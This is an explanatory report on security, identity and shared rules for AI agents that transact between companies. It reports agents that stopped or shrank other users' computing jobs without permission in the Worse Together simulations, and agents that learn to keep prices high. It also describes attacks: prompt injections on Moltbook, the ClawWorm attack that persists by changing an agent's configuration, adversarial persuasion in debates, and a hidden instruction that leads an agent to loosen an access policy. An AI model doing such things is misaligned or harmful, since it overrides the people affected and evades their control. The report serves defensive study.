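OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own devices or in the cloud and talk to through messaging apps. ClawHub supplies skills for it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains that OpenClaw can use local files, install skills made by strangers and interact with other agents. An employee usually needs approval before connecting an agent to company systems, but a consumer can set up OpenClaw without asking anyone.

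Many owners set OpenClaw up badly. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites reports that 63% of internet-connected installations had no authentication, and that 26% of 31,000 skills contained exploitable flaws. The 26% figure is far higher than the rates of malicious skills because it includes honest mistakes.

An attack on one OpenClaw agent can spread to others. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a paper on automated security tests for such agents, describes an experiment called ClawWorm. The attack survived a restart and could pass from one agent to the next because it changed the agent's configuration. It combined the two parts of a worm that Green had warned about.

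Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Reid and colleagues recount that it had more than 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could trace them to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per person. Running many agents isn't necessarily dishonest, but 88 agents that praise the same product may represent one person's opinion. An agent that judges a supplier by how many good reviews it has would be easy to mislead, and a smarter model couldn't correct for this without knowing who owns the reviewing agents.

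A separate assessment of Moltbook, also cited by Reid and colleagues, recorded 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. One participant posted the same attack 60 times. The researchers counted attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Another flaw let anyone edit existing posts without logging in, so an attacker could change a post after a company had checked it. Better engineering can fix this flaw, but the agents would still be reading text from strangers.

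Moltbook provides some of the best live evidence about agents with different owners, although it is an extreme case, since its users had little at stake and many were probably experimenting. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face caused far more harm, but they all belonged to one company.

### Persuasion

A supplier's agent may be able to persuade a purchasing agent to make a bad decision without using hidden instructions. *When collaboration fails* by Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) challenges the usual assumption that every agent in a debate is honest. Reid and colleagues, citing that paper, report that one persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points.

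An earlier study, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* by Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), found almost the same range. Three agents answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. They read one another's answers over three rounds and chose the final answer by majority vote. One agent had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and three small open models.

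Part of such a drop can occur without persuasion, because the adversary also has a vote. Suppose each honest agent is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Three honest agents reach a correct majority with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If an adversary replaces one of them and always votes for a wrong answer, the other two must both be right, which happens with probability *p*². For *p* = 0.8, accuracy falls from 89.6% to 64%, even though the remaining honest agents haven't changed their answers. The effect is smaller when agents make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do.

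The change between the first round and the last is a better measure of persuasion, since the adversary votes in both. By this measure, GPT-3.5 groups lost 20 to 30 percentage points. The results for GPT-4o ranged from a loss of six points to a gain of nearly nine, and its agents agreed with the adversary less as the debate went on. The large drops may therefore mostly reflect weak models. But when the adversary generated several arguments and used the most convincing one, GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points on the questions about misconceptions became a loss of five.

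Newer models can apparently still be swayed by a confident agent, whether or not it is right. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.20 and a Qwen model discussed photographs of plants, with no adversary among them. Grok was one of the less accurate models and changed its answer in only 1.3% of cases, yet its arguments led Qwen to change its answer 324 times.

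In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader received advice from a deliberately misleading adviser. How often the leader rejected the advice depended on the leader's instructions, the task, and the number and order of the agents. A single success rate for persuasion is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the set-up.

These experiments also differ from a purchase because a strong model may answer a medical question correctly without outside evidence and keep to its answer. In a purchase, even a much better model would need outside evidence to check a supplier's claims.

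### Simulated markets

Using agents on both sides of a market could help buyers find arrangements that businesses don't list on their websites, such as a loan of used chairs. People seldom have time to call several sellers and ask about these, but agents can do so with little effort.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study how agents from different owners interact. Agents for invented customers looked for restaurants and building contractors, and agents for invented businesses answered them. The agents could search, send messages, make proposals and pay. The best models came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search function worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew.

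Every model also tended to accept the first proposal it received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer. If Ana's agent behaved the same way, suppliers would gain more by replying faster than by offering better chairs.

Newer models may have less of this bias, but a company could already counter it by having its software hold all the offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order. In the dual-LLM purchase described earlier, ordinary software compares the prices, so the order of arrival makes no difference. Slow search is harder for a company to fix alone, because the marketplace usually runs the search.

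Better models don't necessarily make negotiations fairer. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable agents got significantly better deals from weaker ones. If every company upgrades, the average agent will make fewer mistakes, but a company with a weaker model than its supplier will still be at a disadvantage. Some of that disadvantage isn't a security failure, since people also lose money to better negotiators.

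Agents that bargain well can harm people outside the negotiation too. In German petrol retailing, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, according to research that Reid and colleagues cite. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate, but each could learn from experience that rivals would match a price cut, which made cutting prices pointless. These were not language models, but researchers have seen language model agents raise prices in the same way in simulations, and the German case shows it happening between real competitors. More capable models may well get better at keeping prices high in this way.

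### Separate agents for separate users

Trouble can arise even when nobody is attacking or competing for profit. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 simulated scenarios, of four kinds, in which people share a limited resource but could all accept a sensible compromise. It compared a single agent serving everyone, called a coordinator, with teams in which each person had a separate agent, using up to five recent models.

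In the first, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, programmers tried to get their changes into a software release before a deadline. In the third, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table compares the coordinator with teams whose agents could message one another.

| | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent |
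|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release: value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth kind, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking in which one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

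The causes varied. In the computing test, a smaller share of agents took part as teams grew. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% did something during the test, compared with 10% in teams of 16. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, but the people whose jobs were stopped would be unlikely to consider those runs successful.

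In the personal assistant tests, messages often arrived too late. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but had it in its context when ordering in only 47–67%. Opus 5 teams also made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of runs, according to an AI judge that Paliskara and colleagues had not checked against human judgement.

More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%). Teams without direct messages could still leave information in shared patient notes, which may have been enough.

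Some of these failures look fixable. Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents more instructions, including not to send urgent patients elsewhere and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both figures are higher than the coordinator's, although the coordinator hadn't received the same instructions. In the computing test, adding a team leader told to prioritise the most valuable work helped teams of every size.

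Opus 5 scored higher than Sonnet 5 on the computing budget, but teams of Opus 5 agents still achieved less than half of what an Opus 5 coordinator did. This suggests that part of the problem lies in how the work is divided, and that better models would not fix that part unless the division of work also changed.

Companies that deal with strangers can't easily adopt the most effective arrangements. A single agent acting for both Ana and her supplier would know her maximum price and the supplier's minimum. A team leader needs authority that neither side may want to grant. Another remedy, used in the personal assistant tests, requires neither a shared agent nor a leader. The platform refused to place an order until the agent had read its waiting messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73.1% succeeded with this check and 45.5% succeeded without it. A marketplace could impose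 such a rule on all its users without knowing whom they worked for.

Other simulations show that groups of agents can overuse or underuse shared resources. Reid and colleagues describe one in which agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted fisheries and pastures that they could have used sustainably. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents used too little. So telling agents to use less, or more, won't reliably solve the problem.

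### Payments and other working arrangements

Agents already use other companies' services on a large scale. Stein counted 78 million downloads of MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. About 45 million of those downloads were of official servers, published by registered businesses such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub. Over the same period, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of these tools handle medium-stakes work such as editing files, but financial transactions are growing fast.

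Payment companies are also preparing for agents that buy things. Bansal and colleagues note that Google developed a protocol for agent payments with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses signed "mandates" to record what a user has authorised. This support shows that competing companies can agree on a common format for payments, though agreeing on one for open-ended negotiation is harder. But a mandate doesn't show that the agent chose a good product or an honest seller.

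Downloads are an imperfect measure of success because they count installations, not completed tasks, and many probably come from developers who are only trying out a tool. They also don't show how many payments agents made or how many of those were disputed. Stein cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Without the number of successful payments, we can't tell from these losses whether agents' payments are riskier than people's online payments.

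The widespread use of official servers is still some evidence that agents can sometimes deal safely with outside companies. Typically, a known business offers a fixed set of functions and the agent fills in the details, so the business doesn't have to let a stranger's agent argue with its own. The agent's owner can also check who publishes the server and limit what the agent may spend there.

Companies had gone little further by mid-2026. In their consultations, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. When they did, one agent usually handed a task to the next without discussion. Most of the agent start-ups they knew of sold narrowly limited agents, even though start-ups can usually take more risks. They concluded that it was still unclear how flexible, highly autonomous agents could help an organisation deal with outsiders. Ana's negotiation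 with an unknown supplier is this kind of work, so simulations remain the main evidence on how it would go.

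## Identity, authority and shared rules between organisations

Before Ana's purchasing agent does business with an unknown supplier, each side needs to know which company runs the other's agent and what that agent is authorised to agree to.

Identity and authority are separate, as Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* Identifying the software that sent a request doesn't establish whether a service should allow it. A service can also sometimes confirm that an agent has permission for an action without identifying who gave that permission.

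### A request between two companies

Ana's agent can find the supplier's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in April 2025 for agents built by different companies. The supplier publishes a file called an Agent Card at a fixed address on its website (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). The card names the provider, describes the tasks the agent offers, and lists the addresses for messages and the accepted ways to log in. Ana's agent logs in, sends its enquiry and receives an answer or a task that it can track. The supplier's agent can pause the task until it receives more information or credentials, which would give Ana time to approve an order. Ana's agent sees only what the other agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools.

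Someone who tampers with a card can redirect enquiries to a different server or list abilities the agent doesn't have. AG2, a framework for building agents, therefore supports signed cards. A signature still works on a stored or forwarded copy, but it helps only clients that already trust the signing key. Signatures are optional, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. A2A has no standard interface for searching a registry, so Ana's agent needs the supplier's web address or access to a private directory.

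The supplier also wants to know who is contacting it. Websites have long identified automated visitors by a self-reported name, which anyone can copy, or by network address, which cloud providers share among customers and reassign. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that the network company Cloudflare proposed in 2025, uses signatures instead. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the agent's operator publishes a public key on its own web domain and signs each request with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. The draft protocol recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. A shorter expiry gives someone who captures a request less time to reuse it.

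A signature covers at least the domain the agent is addressing. It covers the body of the message only if the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the text. Without a digest, neither side can use the signature to settle a later dispute about the price in the message.

The signature identifies whoever runs the agent software, which may not be Ana's company. If Ana used a shared agent from an AI provider, the supplier would see the provider's signature. Amazon plans separate signing keys for customers of its agent service. Websites can also act against a single abusive customer of a shared agent by using a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one account, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

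The two sides could use decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials to establish which company an agent acts for. The owner of a decentralised identifier controls it without a central authority, and the identifier leads to a document containing the owner's public keys. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement that others can check. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how three parties use a credential. An issuer, such as a business registry, signs a statement about the supplier. The supplier's agent stores the statement and presents it to Ana's agent, which checks the signature. This check is useful only if Ana's company trusts the registry.

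Many online services already handle authority with OAuth, which lets software act on someone's account using an access token instead of the password. Each token permits certain actions. Many are bearer tokens, which *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares to cash because a thief can use them too. An existing OAuth method, DPoP, ties each token to a key that the software must prove it holds. A newer draft, *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Bormann and colleagues, 2026), would do this with the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. Neither method stops an attacker who controls the agent through an injection, because the agent will sign the attacker's request with its own key.

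A token that lets Ana's agent use the supplier's ordering system doesn't show that Ana's company will honour a €4,000 order. The agent could carry a credential stating its spending limit, but a supplier that saw the limit would know how much to ask for. The agent therefore needs a way to prove that an order is within its authority without revealing the limit.

The agents can also sign the offers they exchange. In OpenAgenet, the registry Xu proposes, a signed request includes the sender's and recipient's identities, a digest of the message, the time and a number the agent never reuses. The supplier can then tell whether someone has altered the request, sent it twice or copied it from a message to another company. Each company logs the exchange, and Ana's company can later revoke the agent's token or key.

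These steps rely on standards at very different stages:

| Step | Standard or protocol | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agent | A2A | Version 1.0.1 is stable and 1.1 is a release candidate |
| Identify the sender | Web Bot Auth | A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) adopted the draft on 1 September |
| Check the principal | Decentralised identifiers, verifiable credentials | Mature as standards, but no widely trusted issuer for agents |
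| Check the authority | OAuth access tokens | In wide use, with changes for agents under discussion |
| Sign the exchange | HTTP Message Signatures | Published in February 2024 |
| Log it | None shared by all companies | The IETF held an exploratory session in November |
| Revoke authority | None shared by all companies | Operators let credentials expire or withdraw keys |

More than 150 organisations back A2A, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud platforms, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Actual use seems narrower, since Rijo reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it. Companies also upgrade at different times. The specification reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and its JavaScript toolkit followed four months later, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*.

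Signed requests are also still uncommon. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, without announcing it. Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on older checks. Until signing is common, a website can't treat a missing signature as evidence that a request is fake.

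In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) lists eight organisations working on AI standards and finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. But Reid and colleagues worry that vendors will adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, which would stop their customers' agents from working together.

### What a federated arrangement adds

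Two agents can pass all of these checks and still interpret "delivery by March" differently, because one company may count a delivery as complete when the goods leave the warehouse and another when they arrive. In a federated arrangement, such as a marketplace, the members can agree on definitions. Reid and colleagues propose that the agreement define terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment", and that the marketplace's software enforce a common message format. The definitions are needed because messages in the same format can still use a term in different senses.

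The members can also keep a joint log. Each member signs a record of what its own agents did, and a shared identity system lets investigators match the records. One common way to make a log tamper-evident is to give each entry a digest that also depends on the previous entry's digest. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry and *H* is the function that computes digests, then

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Changing an old entry changes every later digest, so other members who hold a copy of a recent digest will notice. The signature commits the member to its own account of an event, though it doesn't prove that the event happened. If Ana's company and the supplier have signed different versions of an order, an arbitrator knows that neither rewrote its version after the dispute began.

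Joint tests can find problems that no member would find alone. Ana's company can test its agent against imitations of suppliers' agents, but it has to guess how those agents work. In a shared test environment, the members' real agents can trade with one another, and testers can plant a compromised agent to see whether its instructions spread.

Clearance periods delay when a deal takes effect, so that a person can cancel a mistake. But if Ana has a day to cancel, the supplier has to hold 50 chairs for a day without knowing whether it has sold them. Long periods therefore suit large, unusual orders better than routine ones.

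The rules also have to settle who pays when something goes wrong. Lee and Lee note that an agent has no legal personality, and that the software handling a company's data may be several delegations away from the organisation that signed the contract. A marketplace can make each member responsible for its agents and for any other agents they delegate work to. It can also name an arbitrator and decide in advance what counts as evidence.

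Some controls work only if the marketplace operator imposes them on everyone. If sellers' agents learn to keep prices high, every seller profits, so none has much reason to report it. The operator can look for matching price rises across all sellers and suspend their agents.

Companies have built parts of such arrangements. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers still negotiate through people.

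### A spending limit that changes during a negotiation

Reid and colleagues describe a case in which every identity check could succeed and the purchase would still be unauthorised. A company sends an agent to a marketplace to buy server hardware and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the person responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permissions system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

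Suppose the price is $16,000. If *L*(*t*) is the limit at time *t*, the agent checked that

16,000 ≤ *L*(start) = 20,000

when it should have checked that

16,000 ≤ *L*(commitment) = 10,000

The second condition is false, so a check at the moment of commitment would have stopped the purchase. But the seller may have seen a real company's genuine agent with a properly signed credential for $20,000. The seller has no obvious reason to refuse the order and may already have shipped the hardware.

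Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent confirm its authority before committing and that the marketplace add a cooling-off period. The confirmation is safer if software outside the agent performs it, because an agent under an attacker's control could skip it. The marketplace could refuse any order that the buyer's permissions system has not approved in the last few seconds. A short-lived credential would help less, because one that lasted an hour could leave the old limit in force for up to an hour after the correction.

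If none of these measures is in place, the buyer must use the marketplace's dispute process. The rules could settle such cases in advance by making the buyer pay for orders placed before it notifies the marketplace of a lower limit, and the seller bear the risk of later ones. Each side would then have a reason to act quickly.

### Who writes the rules

Companies can use language models to draft shared rules as well as to follow them. Lee and Lee studied the danger of this in dataspaces, which are systems where companies exchange data under machine-readable agreements. Their main example is trade documents, such as customs declarations.

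In a dataspace, software enforces whatever policy the data's owner has published, so a policy takes effect once it is published, no matter who drafted it. Suppose an exporter has an agent describe its database and draft an access policy. A buyer has hidden an instruction in a value that ended up in the database, and the agent follows it by loosening the policy. If the agent can also publish its draft, the buyer's agents gain access that nobody at the exporter approved.

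Lee and Lee call this the authorship hazard. Under their principle, an agent may be subject to policies but may never put one into force. It can draft a policy, but the publishing system also requires an approval record, which only a person's review can produce. The agent can't change the rules directly, though it can still mislead the reviewer.

Lee and Lee tested how easily a harmful change might go undetected by making 90 separate edits to a sample agreement and testing each on 344,512 requests. Seventy-five of the edits changed what the agreement allowed or required. Of these, 69 changed the policy's text and six changed only how the dataspace classified a field, for instance by treating a confidential field as an ordinary one. A filter that looked for changes in the policy's text missed all six. Its rules, read literally, also missed 33 of the 69 text edits, although a broader reading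 caught all 69. Lee and Lee therefore want people to approve changes in classification too, but the registry this requires doesn't exist yet.

Lee and Lee estimate that a central team reviewing drafts would need one approver for every 20 to 138 members, so a dataspace with 1,000 members would need between eight and 50. An attacker could flood the team with drafts, but a quota for each member would limit this.

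The International Data Spaces Association has proposed that an agent show a credential when it enters the dataspace, whereas Lee and Lee would check each action against the agreement. Checking each action handles the $20,000 case better, because revoking or changing the agreement affects the agent's next action, as long as the software looks up the current version each time. A credential checked only on entry has the same weakness as the purchasing agent's single check.

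Human approval also does not show whose interests the approver serves. A marketplace operator that sells its own goods, for example, has a reason to write rules that favour its own agents.

### Bounded agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, apply the idea of shared rules to whole markets. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. They expect companies to create a large, highly permeable one by accident unless someone intervenes.

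Their main worry is that trouble among the agents could spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a collapse that briefly wiped about $1 trillion off US share values. Agents that negotiate at machine speed could cause similar swings in other markets. A bounded economy could have its own currency, with humans overseeing the points where agents exchange it for ordinary money, so that a crash would do less damage to the wider economy.

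The boundary can't be complete, because a fully sealed economy would be useless. Ana needs real chairs, so the supplier has to buy materials and deliver the finished chairs. No single company can set the boundary either. If Ana's company traded only inside a bounded market while its competitors let their agents trade anywhere, a crash could still reach it through them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective-action problem and see it as the reason the accidental path is the likely one.

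They suggest that regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. This would put something like a managed perimeter around a whole market. It could keep out repeat offenders and slow the spread of a crash, but a registered supplier could still lie about the chairs it sells. Nobody has deployed a market like this at scale, so its benefits remain conjecture.

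### Credentials without a common authority

Outside a marketplace or a regulated economy, no one can require agents to have credentials. Commercial platforms can issue them to their own agents but have little reason to do so for anyone else's. People who run open-source agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. A government could cover its own residents and companies, but not those of other countries.

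Reid and colleagues compare the situation for agents with web encryption before Let's Encrypt, an organisation that automatically issues free certificates to websites. Encrypted connections became nearly universal as a result. Agents have no such issuer, and no single party has both the standing and the funding to create one. Reid and colleagues suggest a government-funded standards body, but none has taken on the job.

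Issuing certificates for agents is harder than issuing them for websites. Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web domain, which software can test in seconds. Confirming that an agent acts for a particular company, with authority to spend a particular sum, requires evidence from that company. Certifying that an agent belongs to a domain would be easier, but Web Bot Auth already lets agents prove this without a central issuer, and a fraudster can buy a domain for a few euros.

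Xu's OpenAgenet avoids a global authority by dividing agents into separate trust domains. In each domain, registrars check an applicant's evidence, and a central service decides whether to accept it. Each directory lists only agents in the fields it is allowed to cover, so a manufacturing directory couldn't list medical agents. OpenAgenet has a prototype and a public pilot. Agents in one domain can verify one another, but dealings between domains still depend on agreements that the domains' operators haven't yet made.

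### Slow revocation

Anyone can check a signed credential without contacting its issuer, which makes checking fast but revocation slow. The issuer may not know who holds a copy or who is about to rely on it, so it can't reliably warn them all. In Web Bot Auth, for example, an operator whose private key is stolen can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their saved copies of the public key.

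Issuers can limit the damage from theft by making credentials expire quickly, for example after an hour. But a million agents would then need 24 million renewals a day, and a fault at the issuer would soon stop them all. Reid and colleagues add that frequent reissue works poorly for long-running agents. Alternatively, a supplier could check with the issuer that a credential is still valid before each deal. Revocation then takes effect almost immediately, but the issuer has to be online all the time and learns which companies are doing business with each other.

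Copying makes agents harder to revoke. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, asks for revocation methods that work when people copy, modify or merge agents. If a copy includes the original's private key, nobody can tell their signatures apart. Revoking the key to stop the copy also stops the legitimate agent.

### Manufactured reputation

Without a trusted issuer, Ana's agent might rely on what other agents report about a supplier. A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent participants, exploits this reliance. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent registers several identities and has some of them report good dealings with another of them. An agent that checks the supplier's record sees many satisfied customers and doesn't know that the supplier controls them all.

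The attack is cheap when identities are. Suppose a supplier has one good review and three bad ones, an approval rate of 25%. With *s* fake good reviews, the rate becomes

(1 + *s*) / (4 + *s*)

It takes only 26 fakes to reach 90%. That many would hardly stand out on Moltbook, where each human owner had an average of 88 agents. A supplier with a terrible record can also abandon its identity and start again with no record.

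Issuers can try to ensure that each person gets only one root credential. Tomašev and colleagues describe two proof-of-personhood systems for this. BrightID relies on people's connections to others it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans the iris to check that each person registers only once. Neither prevents people from selling or lending their credentials. Business customers need a different check, because one person can own several companies.

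Another remedy is to tie every agent to its principal. One person could still run 88 agents, but a reputation system would count their reviews as one opinion. This fails if the attacker has taken over other people's agents, because those agents have different owners. Marketplaces can also look for suspicious patterns, such as many accounts that review only one another, as they already do to catch fake reviews by humans.

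Even honest reports can produce a misleading reputation. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that language models give too much weight to praise when they combine reports, so a good reputation system would have to reward critical reports. The researchers know of no working system that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects this bias.

### The privacy cost of identification

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere to show who owns it, others can use that identifier to track the owner. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. That request reveals much more about the person than a list of the airline websites they visited would. No single company needs all of these facts, but several could combine what they know if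 the agent used the same identifier with each.

Companies have secrets of this kind too. If suppliers could link all of Ana's enquiries, they might work out that she needs chairs urgently and has found few alternatives.

An agent can reveal less by showing each counterparty only the information that counterparty needs. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would let an agent disclose some parts of its Agent Card publicly and others only internally. Hashing a user ID hides the customer's name, but websites that received the same hashed ID could still combine their records on that customer.

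A different identifier for each counterparty would prevent this, but it would also help an attacker hide that 26 reviews came from one person. A trusted issuer could prevent both problems by keeping secret who owns each identity and confirming only that two identities have different owners. The issuer would then hold the information that users wanted to protect, unless a cryptographic method could do the check without that information.

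Identity requirements can also exclude legitimate users. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is a central benefit of the open internet, because people use it to find, preserve and analyse what is online. If websites admitted only agents with approved identities, researchers and small developers might lose access along with abusers. Websites could reduce this risk by requiring identification for purchases but not for reading public pages.

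### What a valid identity proves

A valid identity shows where a message came from, but not whether it is true or safe. If a supplier's agent signs an €80 quote for a chair that the supplier will invoice at €120, Ana's agent can verify the signature, the company and the other agent's authority to sell, and Ana will still pay too much. An honest supplier's agent could also pick up a malicious instruction from a web page and pass it on with a valid signature. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same limit for shared ledgers. They can preserve identities, permissions and records that several organisations rely on, but they can't determine whether a statement is true or a tool call is safe.

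Defenders of identity systems can reply that accountability discourages abuse. If Ana can prove who signed the quote, she can demand her money back, sue or have the supplier expelled from a marketplace. A supplier that expects this has less reason to lie. Let *G* be the gain from a lie, *q* the chance that someone detects it and holds the supplier responsible, and *P* the penalty. Lying pays only if

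*G* > *q* × *P*

Overcharging by €40 on each of 50 chairs brings in €2,000. If the supplier has a 10% chance (*q*) of facing consequences, the penalty (*P*) has to exceed €20,000 to make the lie unprofitable. A joint log raises *q* by preserving evidence. An established company has assets and future sales to lose, which raises *P*. For a fraudster who can abandon one identity and register another, *P* may be little more than the price of a new domain.

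Deterrence works through the people behind an agent, since the agent has nothing to lose. If an attacker has hijacked a supplier's agent, the threat of a lawsuit won't deter the attacker, but it gives the supplier a reason to secure its agent better. Deterrence is also weak when the supplier would gain more from one betrayal than from all future business, or when no court that Ana's company can afford to use can reach the supplier.

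Identifying the parties helps more with card payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase, so a dispute starts with known parties and a record of the payment. An order of chairs from a registered company is similar, because Ana will see the invoice and can prove what the supplier promised. But if the supplier's agent learns her maximum price and uses it in the next negotiation, she may never find out, so knowing which company she dealt with will do little to deter this.

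## Agreements that strangers can verify

If the supplier's agent never learns Ana's maximum price, it can't use the figure in a later negotiation, and her company doesn't need to catch it doing so. Both sides could still follow a protocol, an agreed procedure whose properties each can check, to find out whether a deal is possible. Ana's company would then rely on the protocol rather than the supplier's discretion to keep her maximum price secret.

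The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research into such protocols. *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's thesis behind this funding programme, treats a security protocol as a kind of contract because it binds the parties to certain behaviour. ARIA wants agents to be able to make and enforce these contracts with strangers, quickly and without an intermediary.

### From a request to a report

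ARIA divides the job into four parts. For Ana's chairs, they might go like this:

1. **Gather the user's policy.** Ana's agent turns her vague wishes into exact rules. It may reveal the quantity and the delivery date, but not her maximum price.
2. **Negotiate a shared policy.** The supplier's agent won't reveal its minimum price either. The agents agree that each side will learn only whether the two prices leave room for a deal.
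3. **Choose a protocol.** A component that ARIA calls the security reasoner finds or designs a method that satisfies the shared policy.
4. **Report verifiably.** The agent gives Ana a short account of what happened, with evidence she can check.

ARIA believes it can make progress on coordination between agents even while the agents are "stupid" or "misaligned". That is plausible for the third part, since a sound protocol protects Ana's secret however badly the other agent behaves. It is less plausible for the first, because if Ana's agent misunderstands her and writes the wrong rules, the protocol will enforce them.

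ARIA describes four levels of security reasoner: an assistant that advises a person, an orchestrator that picks from known protocols, an engineer that designs new ones, and a researcher that discovers new cryptography. Buying chairs requires only the orchestrator. A newly designed protocol would also be riskier, for the same reason that Anthropic's own proxy failed in Cowork while the standard components did not.

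The orchestrator could choose from four main building blocks:

| Building block | Use in the purchase | Main cost | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Fixing a bid before anyone opens the others | Very little computation | The mathematics can't be broken, and bidders have a reason to open their bids |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proving that an order is within a secret spending limit | Milliseconds for a simple check | The secret number is the real one |
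| Secure multi-party computation | Comparing two secret prices | Many messages, with both sides online | The parties follow the steps, or the protocol can detect cheating |
| Trusted execution environment | Running a whole negotiation in private | Special hardware | The chip is secure, its maker is honest and the program has no flaws |

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A binding commitment lets a supplier fix its price without revealing it yet. The supplier combines the price with a random number and publishes a code computed from the two. Later it reveals both numbers, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the price hasn't changed. If all the suppliers commit before any of them reveals a price, none can undercut the others after seeing their bids. A supplier could still refuse to reveal a bid it regrets, so the rules may need to require a deposit.

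*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) applies this to language models that evaluate one another. The software withholds identifying information from the judging agent until a commitment on a blockchain is final, so outsiders don't have to trust the operator's claim that the test was blind. The study was a small pilot with few questions.

One widely used type, the Pedersen commitment, also allows arithmetic on the hidden number. To commit to a value *v*, the sender picks a random number *r* and publishes

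*C* = *vG* + *rH*

where *G* and *H* are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. *C* reveals nothing about *v*, and the sender can't later pass it off as a commitment to another value without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

With such a commitment, Ana's agent can prove that a €4,000 order is within its authority without revealing its spending limit *L*, which an ordinary credential would give away. The company signs a commitment to *L*, from which anyone can subtract the price of the order:

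*C* − 4,000*G* = (*L* − 4,000)*G* + *rH*

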